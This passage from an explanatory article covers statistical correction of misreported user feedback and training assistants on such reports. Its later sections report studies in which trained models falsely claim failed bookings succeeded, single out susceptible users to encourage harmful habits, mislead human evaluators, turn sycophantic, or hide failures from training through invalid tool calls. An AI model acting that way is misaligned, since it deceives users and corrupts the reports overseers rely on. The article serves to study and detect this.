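An operator who sets the two figures this way and applies them to the same counts will get an estimate centred on 50%, whatever the counts are. The operator could still use the method to detect later changes in quality if users' voting habits stay the same. To learn the level of quality, the operator needs figures obtained without assuming the answer, such as from a small random sample of users whose satisfaction someone has checked.

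A good fit to the data also does not show that a model's estimate is correct. A model that did not account for the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied voters estimated 36%, yet it predicted the votes almost as well as the informed model. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise against choosing between corrections mainly by how well they predict the feedback.

### Separating quality from length

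Developers who rank answers with a language-model judge face a similar problem, since many judges rate longer answers higher. A common remedy is to add answer length to the statistical model, estimate how much it raises the judge's ratings, and subtract that amount. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this effect cannot be estimated from comparisons between answers.

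In Xu and colleagues' model, the judge responds to an answer's quality plus a bonus for being elaborate. If the bonus were one point smaller and every elaborate answer were one point better, the judge would make the same choices. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of judgments from real models. When they changed the assumed bonus and re-estimated the qualities, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places. Sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest contained no more information about the bonus.

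The usual correction still produces an estimate, because its prior assumes that quality is unrelated to length. When Xu and colleagues constructed answers for which this was true, the correction raised the share of the best answers found by five cheaper judges by 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, a collection of summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, it lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

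Xu and colleagues solved this problem with a different design, writing each answer in a short and an elaborate version with the same content. Because quality is equal within each pair, a preference for the elaborate version directly measures the bonus for elaboration, once the model allows for the order in which the judge sees the two versions. With this design, more comparisons did add information.

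An operator could adapt the idea by randomly varying the wording of an agent's closing message after the task has ended. The true outcomes would then be the same on average under both wordings. If 27% of users reported success after a neutral message and 35% did after a warm one, the wording would account for the eight extra points. The comparison would not detect misreporting that occurs equally under both messages. Without checking outcomes, the operator also could not tell whether the extra reports were false claims or successes that users would otherwise not have mentioned.

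Xu and colleagues also propose using a few trusted "anchor" labels to decide whether to apply the length correction. They apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more anchors, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials.

Those trials reused only 60 independent sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule was also conservative. When the correction would have helped, the rule applied it 22% of the time with five anchors and 59% with 40.

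## Using corrected reports as a training reward

An operator can use reports to improve an assistant as well as to measure it, through reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, and the operator gives it a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely, which raises the average reward over many thousands of replies. If the reward is 1 whenever a user reports success, training raises the reported rate p, but the operator wants to raise the true rate θ.

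### The corrected reward

Ideally, every true success would earn a reward of 1 and every failure 0. The operator sees only the report F, but it can replace F with

(F − f) / (Se − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to one user at a time. In the running example, a reported success gets a reward of 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06 and a reported failure gets −0.10 / 0.85 = −0.12. Abstainers report success 95% of the time, so their average reward is 0.95 × 1.06 − 0.05 × 0.12, which rounds to 1. Smokers report success 10% of the time, so their average reward is 0.10 × 1.06 − 0.90 × 0.12, which rounds to 0.

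Individual rewards can still be wrong. A reply to a smoker who falsely claims to have quit earns 1.06, although the average reward over many smokers is zero. The rewards also grow more extreme as reports become less accurate. If 60% of abstainers and 40% of smokers say they quit, a reported success earns 3 and a reported failure earns −2.

The idea comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues considered yes-or-no labels that are sometimes flipped at random, with a probability that depends on the true label. They showed how to compute a training penalty from these noisy labels that is correct on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) applied the same correction to rewards, including those with more than two levels. Rewards with five levels require estimating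 20 error rates, compared with two for yes-or-no labels.

The error rates still have to be estimated. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), Hendrycks and colleagues did this with a small set of labels that experts had checked, which served as a verified subsample. They trained a classifier on the unchecked labels, used the checked ones to estimate how often each true label was recorded as each wrong one, and then trained a second classifier that allowed for those errors.

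### Why the preferred reply stays the same

The corrected reward equals F/J minus the constant f/J. If Se and f are the same for all replies, the correction only rescales and shifts the rewards, so the reply with the higher average reward before correction still has the higher average afterward.

Suppose one way of advising smokers leads 20% of them to quit and another leads 18% to quit, while the reported rates are 27% and 25.3%. The corrected rewards average 0.20 and 0.18, which restores the true gap and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the second way is warmer and, like version B of the assistant earlier, draws more false claims of quitting, those claims can put it ahead in the reports. Applying the same correction to both then keeps it ahead, and training favours the worse advice.

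The shift adds the same bonus to every reply, which has no effect on average because the model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to one and so cannot all rise. The rescaling makes each training step larger, which the operator could also do by raising the learning rate.

Rescaling matters more when the training objective has a second term, such as the **KL penalty** that developers often add to discourage the model from moving away from its starting point. Misreporting shrinks the differences between rewards by a factor of J but doesn't change the penalty, so the model stays closer to where it started. Dividing the rewards by J restores their differences to the original size relative to the penalty.

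Correcting reports can change what the model learns if error rates differ between groups of users that the operator can tell apart. Suppose J is 0.85 for half of the users and 0.2 for the other half. A change in the advice lowers the quit rate by 1 point in the first half and raises it by 3 points in the second, so the overall quit rate rises by 1 point. The reported rate falls by 0.85 points in the first half and rises by only 0.6 in the second, so training on raw reports would discourage the change. Dividing each half's reports by its own J would make training favor the change, but would also multiply the random noise in the second half's reports by five.

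### How GRPO cancels the correction

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, removes even the rescaling. It samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of five replies lead to reports of success. The raw rewards have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so after standardisation a success becomes 1.22 and a failure −0.82. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.58, which gives the same standardised values, so the model learns the same thing from both.

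El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, get around this by changing the number that GRPO divides by. Misreporting makes the corrected rewards vary more than the true outcomes do, and dividing by this larger spread makes the training steps too small. They estimate the variance of the true outcomes by subtracting the part that comes from misreporting:

Z = Var(corrected reward) − [θ·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − θ)·f(1 − f)] / J²

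Here θ is the group's average corrected reward. For the smokers, Z averages 0.273 − 0.113 = 0.16, which is the variance of an outcome that occurs 20% of the time. Dividing by √Z makes the training steps about 1.3 times as large, which is the size they would be with perfect reports.

This adjustment multiplies the rewards for all replies to a prompt by the same number, so it changes how much the prompt counts in training but not which reply does best. Z is also hard to estimate from the five replies per prompt that El Mansouri and colleagues used. With the poor reports above, one reported success among five gives a Z of −1 and two give 1.5, although the variance of a yes-or-no outcome must lie between 0 and 0.25. The researchers replace negative values with a small positive number, but dividing by it could give the prompt a very large weight.

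### Results with estimated error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two small language models. In place of users, they used existing reward models, which are trained to score answers.

To estimate the reward models' error rates, they held out 20% of the 7,473 training problems, or about 1,494. They kept the correct answers to half of these and altered numbers in the others to make them wrong. For programming problems they made wrong answers by adding bugs. The last two columns show the language models' accuracy after training without and with the correction:

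| Reward model | Se | f | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 61% | 2% | 0.59 | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 68% | 22% | 0.46 | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 77% | 53% | 0.24 | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

These runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction therefore only multiplied the rewards by 1/J. In the best case, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%, this factor was 1.7. Lowering the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to about 0.006 would have changed the balance between the reward and the penalty by the same amount, without any estimate of Se or f.

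Chance may also explain part of the gains, since the experiments used a single random seed. With ordinary GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the variance should have changed nothing, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The full method beat uncorrected training by just under 3 points in both cases, which is smaller than the 3.7-point drop.

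In another test, El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct rewards at known rates. Llama reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting its training problems too closely. But the correction is designed only to match perfect rewards on average, so the five-point lead could also come from considerable variation between runs.

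Most of the experiments also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change a reply's probability. In short runs with artificial noise, restoring clipping without the correction raised Llama's accuracy by about 6 to 7 points. The correction alone raised it by about as much. Using both in these runs gave 4 to 8 points more than clipping alone.

The altered answers are another weakness because a reward model may spot a changed number more easily than a mistake that a language model makes by itself. If so, the real f is higher than the estimate. AceMath has the higher estimated J of the two mathematics reward models, so training with it should work better, but both language models learned less from it. An operator that tests its own users avoids this problem because it uses false claims that the users actually made.

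### How precisely J must be known

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, to estimate J to within a fraction δ of its value with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

2·ln(4/η) / (δ²·J²)

verified successes and the same number of verified failures. The required number grows as 1/J². For an estimate within 10% at 95% confidence, it is about 1,200 of each when J is 0.85, and about 22,000 of each when J is 0.2. With their 747 of each, the formula guarantees J only to within 18% for AceMath and 24% for the other mathematics reward model.

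The formula covers the worst case, and fewer checks are often enough. The 400 tests in the running example would usually estimate J to within about 7%.

Errors in these estimates also matter less for training than for measurement. A wrong f biases an estimated quit rate, but in training with Dr. GRPO it shifts all the rewards equally and so has no effect. A wrong J makes the training steps too large or too small, and reverses their direction only if the estimate has the wrong sign.

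### Backward and forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the corrected reward a **backward correction**, because it reverses the errors. They compare it with a **forward correction**, which needs only the sensitivity and gives each reply the weight F − Se. For the quit-smoking assistant, the weights are:

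| | Reported success | Reported failure | Average for abstainers | Average for smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw report** | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **Backward correction** | 1.06 | −0.12 | 1 | 0 |
| **Forward correction** | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.85 |

The forward correction trains the model mainly by penalising failures. It avoids dividing by J, so the weights stay moderate even when reports are poor. But it differs from the raw report only by a constant, and the backward correction differs only by a constant and a scale, so on average all three update the model in the same direction. Cai and colleagues point out that subtracting the group average and standardising would make the corrected updates identical to the uncorrected ones, so they train on the corrected weights without standardising them within the group. They argue that the constants then matter in practice because training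 uses small batches, clipping and a KL penalty.

They estimate sensitivity during training. A rule-based program checks each answer but rejects some correct ones, for example because of their format. A small language model rechecks a random share of the rejected answers, and they weight each error it finds by the inverse of that share, just as an operator weights audited users by 1/π. They assume that every answer the program accepts is right. If an operator likewise assumed that every claim to have quit was true, it would estimate Se as 2,700 / 2,800, or 96.4%, instead of 95%. That error would be harmless here because it only changes the constant.

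In one experiment, f was 20% throughout, while Se was 95% for answers in common formats and 55% for answers in unusual ones. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% |

Gains this large are surprising when the corrected and raw rewards differ only by a shift and a scale. The corrected runs also dropped the standardisation that ordinary GRPO applies, so they differed from the raw runs in two ways. Training on raw rewards without standardisation would show how much of the gain came from the correction.

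The gains were smaller with the rule-based program's real errors. Across four language models, the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with training on the program's uncorrected rewards. For three of the four models, using the small model's rechecks to overturn rejections, without the forward correction, gave lower accuracy than using the program alone.

Cai and colleagues also gave both methods wrong error rates on purpose. The backward correction did worse when the rates were too high, since this makes J too small and the rewards too large. The forward correction hardly changed.

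### When J falls to zero and below

Without a correction, J determines whether training helps at all. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a simplified model that gives either a right or a wrong answer to a prompt. Under GRPO, the rate at which its success rate θ changes is proportional to

(J/σ) · [θ(1 − θ)]²

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, θ rises towards 100%. If J is zero, θ has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, θ falls towards zero. Errors in the reward slow the learning but do not reverse it as long as J is positive.

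They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems with artificial errors in the rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The results after two passes through the training problems are averages of five runs:

| Se | f | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
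| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

A J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than missed successes, and the formula suggests this is because they raise σ more. At the starting success rate, a reward that misses 70% of successes but has no false positives is positive only about 4% of the time, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.6. A reward that catches every success but has a false-positive rate f of 70% is positive 74% of the time, and J/σ is only 0.7. Most users of a quit-smoking assistant also fail to quit, so false claims of success would slow its training more than unreported successes would.

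Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change how fast a model learns but not its final result. Their runs ended after 1,410 steps, when the models with a J of 0.3 were still about five points or more behind the model with perfect rewards, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have caught up. The analysis also assumes no KL penalty. They find that with a penalty, θ settles where the reward and the penalty balance, which is at a lower value when J is smaller. More training would not close that gap, but dividing the rewards by J might.

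### Where the studies agree

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, including these experiments. It finds broad agreement that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a KL penalty applies. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, versus 75.9% without flips. However, a positive J does not guarantee successful training. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, which corresponds to a J of 0.4.

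Errors do more damage when they depend on what the model writes. Gupta and Joshi found that neither correction method had been tested against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

The corrections also assume that the checker errs at the same rate on all wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on incorrect reference answers, which reward some wrong replies and reject right ones. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 8% to 10% lower than with clean data, and existing improvements to the training algorithm did no better than basic GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers came from the model itself, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. They argue that some researchers call imperfect rewards good enough and others call them destructive because the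 two groups studied different kinds of error.

The choice of models and benchmarks limits all of this evidence. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards, but it also improved by 21.4 points with random rewards, which have a J of zero. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. An improvement on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of the reward's quality.

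### From mathematics and code to user reports

These experiments use mathematics and coding problems, where researchers can easily check the true result and the model can try the same problem many times. A quit-smoking assistant gives each user one course of advice and waits weeks or months for one report. To use GRPO, the operator would have to group similar users, or train another model to predict reports and use its predictions as rewards, which would add that model's own errors.

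Errors in user reports behave like the random errors in these studies only if the reports depend on the true outcome and not on how the assistant wrote its replies. This is doubtful when the assistant talked to the same person who files the report. Suppose two replies both fail to help, but 5% of users falsely report success after a blunt reply and 20% do after a warm one. With an average f of 10%, the corrected rewards are −0.06 and 0.12, so training makes the warm but unhelpful reply more likely. Cai and colleagues show that this bias remains whenever, among replies with the same true outcome, reporting errors vary with features of the reply that training can change. The error rates must also stay the same as the assistant learns, or the operator must keep measuring them.

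Differences in honesty between users don't mislead the model about which reply is better for a given user, as long as each user's honesty does not depend on the reply and J is positive for these users. An operator may not know whether J is positive. In the earlier thumbs-up example, J was only 0.04, and after 400 random tests its 95% interval would run from roughly −0.01 to 0.09. The operator could not rule out that training on those ratings would make the assistant worse.

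## How training on reports changes the error being corrected

Training makes warm but unhelpful replies more common, which leads more smokers to say they have quit. The error rates the operator measured before training therefore no longer apply to the trained assistant.

### Three ways to raise the reported rate

The reported rate is p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·f, so an assistant trained on reports can earn more reward by raising the true success rate θ, the sensitivity Se, or the false-claim rate f. In the running example, one extra point of true success raises the reported rate by 0.85 points. An extra point of sensitivity raises it by only 0.20 points, and sensitivity can rise by at most five points. An extra point of f raises it by 0.80 points, because 80% of users still smoke and any of them could make a false claim.

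Training therefore rewards false claims of quitting almost as much as real quitting, and the false claims are probably easier to produce. Helping someone quit takes weeks and often fails, while a few words of congratulation may be enough to make a smoker reluctant to admit a relapse.

Suppose training leaves the true quit rate at 20% but raises f from 10% to 25%. The reported rate climbs from 27% to 0.19 + 0.20 = 39%. An operator who keeps using the 400 tests from before training gets these estimates:

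| Correction using the old tests | Estimate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 34.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 32.0% |
| Double sampling | 28.3% |

Rogan–Gladen was the only one of the three that stayed correct in January, when the true rate had changed but the error rates had not. Here it does worst, because it treats the whole rise in reported quitting as real. The true rate is far outside its 95% interval of 30.7% to 37.5%. The operator could not detect this error from the reports alone, since a true rate of 34% with the old error rates would also produce a reported rate of 39%.

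The drift also weakens the incentive to help. As f rises to 25%, Youden's J falls from 0.85 to 0.70, so each additional person who really quits adds less to the reward. Systems that usually succeed have less to gain from false reports. For a booking agent that succeeds 95% of the time, raising f by one percentage point adds only 0.05 points to the reported success rate.

### A booking that never happened

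In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on the approval of users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second. They repeated this with new conversations from the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

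In one task, the user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The model calls a booking tool, which returns an error such as a failed database connection. The user sees the model's messages but not the error, and tends to give a low rating if the model mentions it. Over several rounds of training, the model learned not to mention it. Sometimes it said the booking had gone through, and sometimes it asked for more details as if it had not yet tried, or questioned whether the user should travel at all.

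Because the tool always failed, the true success rate was zero before and after training. If a thumbs up counts as a report of success, every gain in approval was a rise in f, the share of failures reported as successes. A correction based on the original model's error rates would have attributed the extra approval to successful bookings. The tool's log recorded each error, so anyone who compared a few dozen random conversations with the log would have found the false claims.

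The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The log shows no booking in either case, and an auditor might well record a user who was talked out of booking as one who changed their mind.

The study involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They found similar behaviour in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

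### When only 2% of users are affected

In another task, simulated users told the model about habits such as smoking, drinking or gambling, and only some of them gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored no worse than it had before training.

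The profiles of the susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could also identify them from less obvious clues. In a follow-up experiment where half of the users were susceptible, it learned to identify them by their favourite colour. In another, both groups began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could identify the susceptible users only from the conversation that followed. It encouraged harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

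For the quit-smoking assistant, 2% would be 200 of the 10,000 users. A random audit of 100 users would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of them and about a 40% chance of including at most one. Even an audit that included one or two might reveal nothing, because about eight ordinary smokers in the same 100 would also make false claims.

The average barely moves either. If all 160 smokers among these 200 users claimed success, instead of the usual 16, f would rise from 10% to 11.8% and the reported rate from 27% to 28.4%. With 400 random tests, the standard error of f is about 1.7 points, so the operator would probably miss the change.

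### Did training make people worse judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured f with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgments and then trains a language model to score well on it. The researchers applied it to two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a short program.

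They then asked 35 people experienced in reading work and 10 computing students to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per question with access to the passage, while programmers had ten and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned more money, so evaluators had a reason to be careful. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated f only from questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly:

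| Task and reward | f before training | f after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests as reward | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although correctness hardly improved. In the first reading experiment, the share of judgments that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. If half of the answers were correct, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17, so evaluators had become more likely to approve a wrong answer than a correct one.

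The programming results suggest how this happened. Evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, and the reward also depended on simple tests. Trained models often wrote faulty programs that passed every test an evaluator thought to try. Their code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether answers were correct, more answers were correct and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

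### The dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain many of these findings. Carroll had also co-led the booking study. The critics object to the evidence that ordinary RLHF rewards misleading people, but they accept that training on feedback can do so.

The training software kept only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage, out of about 5,000. GPT-4o rated nearly nine in ten of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write convincing answers. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

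The critics fixed and reran the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but the older model or the original prompts may also have contributed to the first result.

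They did not rerun the study with human evaluators, the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. Their repair therefore shows that θ can rise when the model has the information it needs, but not what happens to f. People might still accept more of the remaining wrong answers than before.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model, since a real judge with a few minutes cannot check a long text either. They said shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. The critics pointed out that the original paper had not mentioned the shortened or missing passages.

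The human measurements are still valid. After this training, people accepted more wrong answers, so a developer who had measured f beforehand and reused it would have overestimated the model's accuracy. The experiments do not establish how large the effect is when a model can also earn reward by getting better at the task. A quit-smoking assistant may resemble the original experiment more than the repaired one, because it has few ways to make people quit and its reward depends on what they report.

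### ChatGPT's thumbs up

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI gave this explanation after the fact and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

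OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as its reward. The company compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well.

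The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that the version won these comparisons because users came back more often, and that the team in charge of the model's tone had warned that it was too flattering. It also says that the older version OpenAI restored had problems of its own. Restoring an earlier version brings back its error rates, which may also be unmeasured. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes early signs of trouble in March, when company leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

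OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with harms that users notice later. But long-term satisfaction is still self-reported, so it would not reveal a false belief that users never come to doubt.

### What other deployed systems learned

Meta published a more controlled test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a reply. They then randomly assigned real users to the original or one of two trained versions, with at least a million prompts for each version.

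| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one.

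Goodbyes alone explain little of the gain. If replies with goodbyes received hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share of all replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to identify as a trick and which some users may value. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, so the test does not show that users were helped less.

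Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. That correlation came from ordinary use, and training on hearts can break it by producing hearts in ways unrelated to what made those users return.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one round of improvements increased the share of the agent's edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. They also describe two ways the agent avoided bad feedback without doing better work.

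Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that editing was declining.

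The first trick changed which failures the operator counted, without changing Se or f. This could raise the measured success rate even if every remaining report were accurate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users because they want to get their work done. This is persuasive when code visibly fails, but less so when users cannot see the failure, as in the booking task, or do not recognise it.

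In a study from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that a growing share of rated Claude conversations had the potential to mislead users or override their values between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics does not fully explain it. Changes in who gives ratings might explain it, and the data cannot show whether training contributed.

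They also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such behaviour, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select the best one. The selected replies showed the behaviour about as often as replies picked without the model. The model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it lacked the clear bias found in users' thumbs ratings.

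### Testing again after each round

The operator can deal with drifting error rates by testing a new random sample of users after every training round and discarding the old rates. The new estimate is unbiased whatever training has done to the reports, because it depends on random selection and not on honesty. If f has risen to 25%, 400 fresh tests should look like this on average:

| | Abstinent | Still smoking | Total |
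|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports quitting** | 76 | 80 | 156 |
| **Does not report quitting** | 4 | 240 | 244 |
| **Total** | 80 | 320 | 400 |

According to the tests, the true rate is still 20% after training, but the share of claims that are true has fallen from 70% to 49%.

However, drift reduces the precision gained from each test when it is combined with the reports. Before training, each test combined with the reports was worth up to 2.4 tests used alone. With f at 25%, it is worth at most 1.5. The standard error of the best combined estimate rises from 1.3 to 1.7 points, and the operator would need about 630 tests to bring it back to 1.3.

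Keeping the old error rates until a small check shows a change is risky, because the check can miss gradual drift. With 400 tests before and 400 after, a jump from 10% to 25% would be obvious. But if f rose by 1.5 points in each of ten rounds, comparing consecutive rounds would detect any one step less than 10% of the time, even though the total rise would be 15 points. Comparing each round with the first would reveal the accumulated change sooner.

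**Stratified sampling**, which draws the sample separately from each user group, ensures that every group is represented. It can be done with the same total of 400 tests. With four equal groups, each would get 100 tests and about 80 verified smokers, enough to estimate an f of 10% with a standard error of 3.4 points. Matching the precision of the original overall estimate within every group would take 400 tests per group.

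A small group that training might target needs a higher sampling rate. Suppose the operator can identify 200 users who seem unusually dependent on the assistant. A random sample of 400 users would include about eight of them. If the operator instead tests 60 of these 200 and 400 of the other 9,800, it should find about 48 smokers among the 60. At the usual f, about five of those smokers would falsely claim success. If training had raised the group's f to 90%, about 43 would. To estimate the overall rate, the operator weights each tested user in the small group by 3.3 and every other tested user by 24.5.

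If each test costs $20 with postage and reminders, an invented but convenient price, the options cost:

| Tests after each round | Number | Cost per round | Cost of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who claim to have quit only | 100 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Random sample, or 100 from each of four groups | 400 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| 400 plus 60 from a small group at risk | 460 | $9,200 | $92,000 |
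| 400 from each of four groups | 1,600 | $32,000 | $320,000 |

The cheapest option is to test 100 people who claim to have quit. If the share of true claims fell from 70% to 49%, the operator would detect the fall about nine times in ten. It could run this check after minor updates and use the full sample after major ones. The operator could not tell from this check whether the assistant had also changed how many successful quitters don't report quitting.

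### What repeated tests can miss

Stratification works only if the operator knows which groups to separate. Signs of dependence are a reasonable place to start, since Sharma and colleagues found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions. If the same share applied to users, a random sample of 400 would include no severely vulnerable users about a quarter of the time. But the experiment with favourite colours shows that a model can single people out by a trait no auditor would think to check. The operator could also group conversations by what the assistant did, such as how often it praised the user or discouraged them from acting.

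Training can also change who answers the survey. If half of the smokers who would have admitted failure ignored the question to avoid disappointing the assistant, even perfect tests of the people who answered would give a quit rate of 31% instead of the true 20%. The operator must therefore test people who never answered as well. Cursor's discarded tool calls caused the same kind of missing data.

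Training on user reports can bias expert audits along with the reports themselves. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves may be misled just as their evaluators were. Breath tests and server logs are safer because persuasive writing does not affect what they record. They become less reliable if the operator starts rewarding the assistant for passed tests, since the assistant could then coach people to stop smoking just before a breath test.

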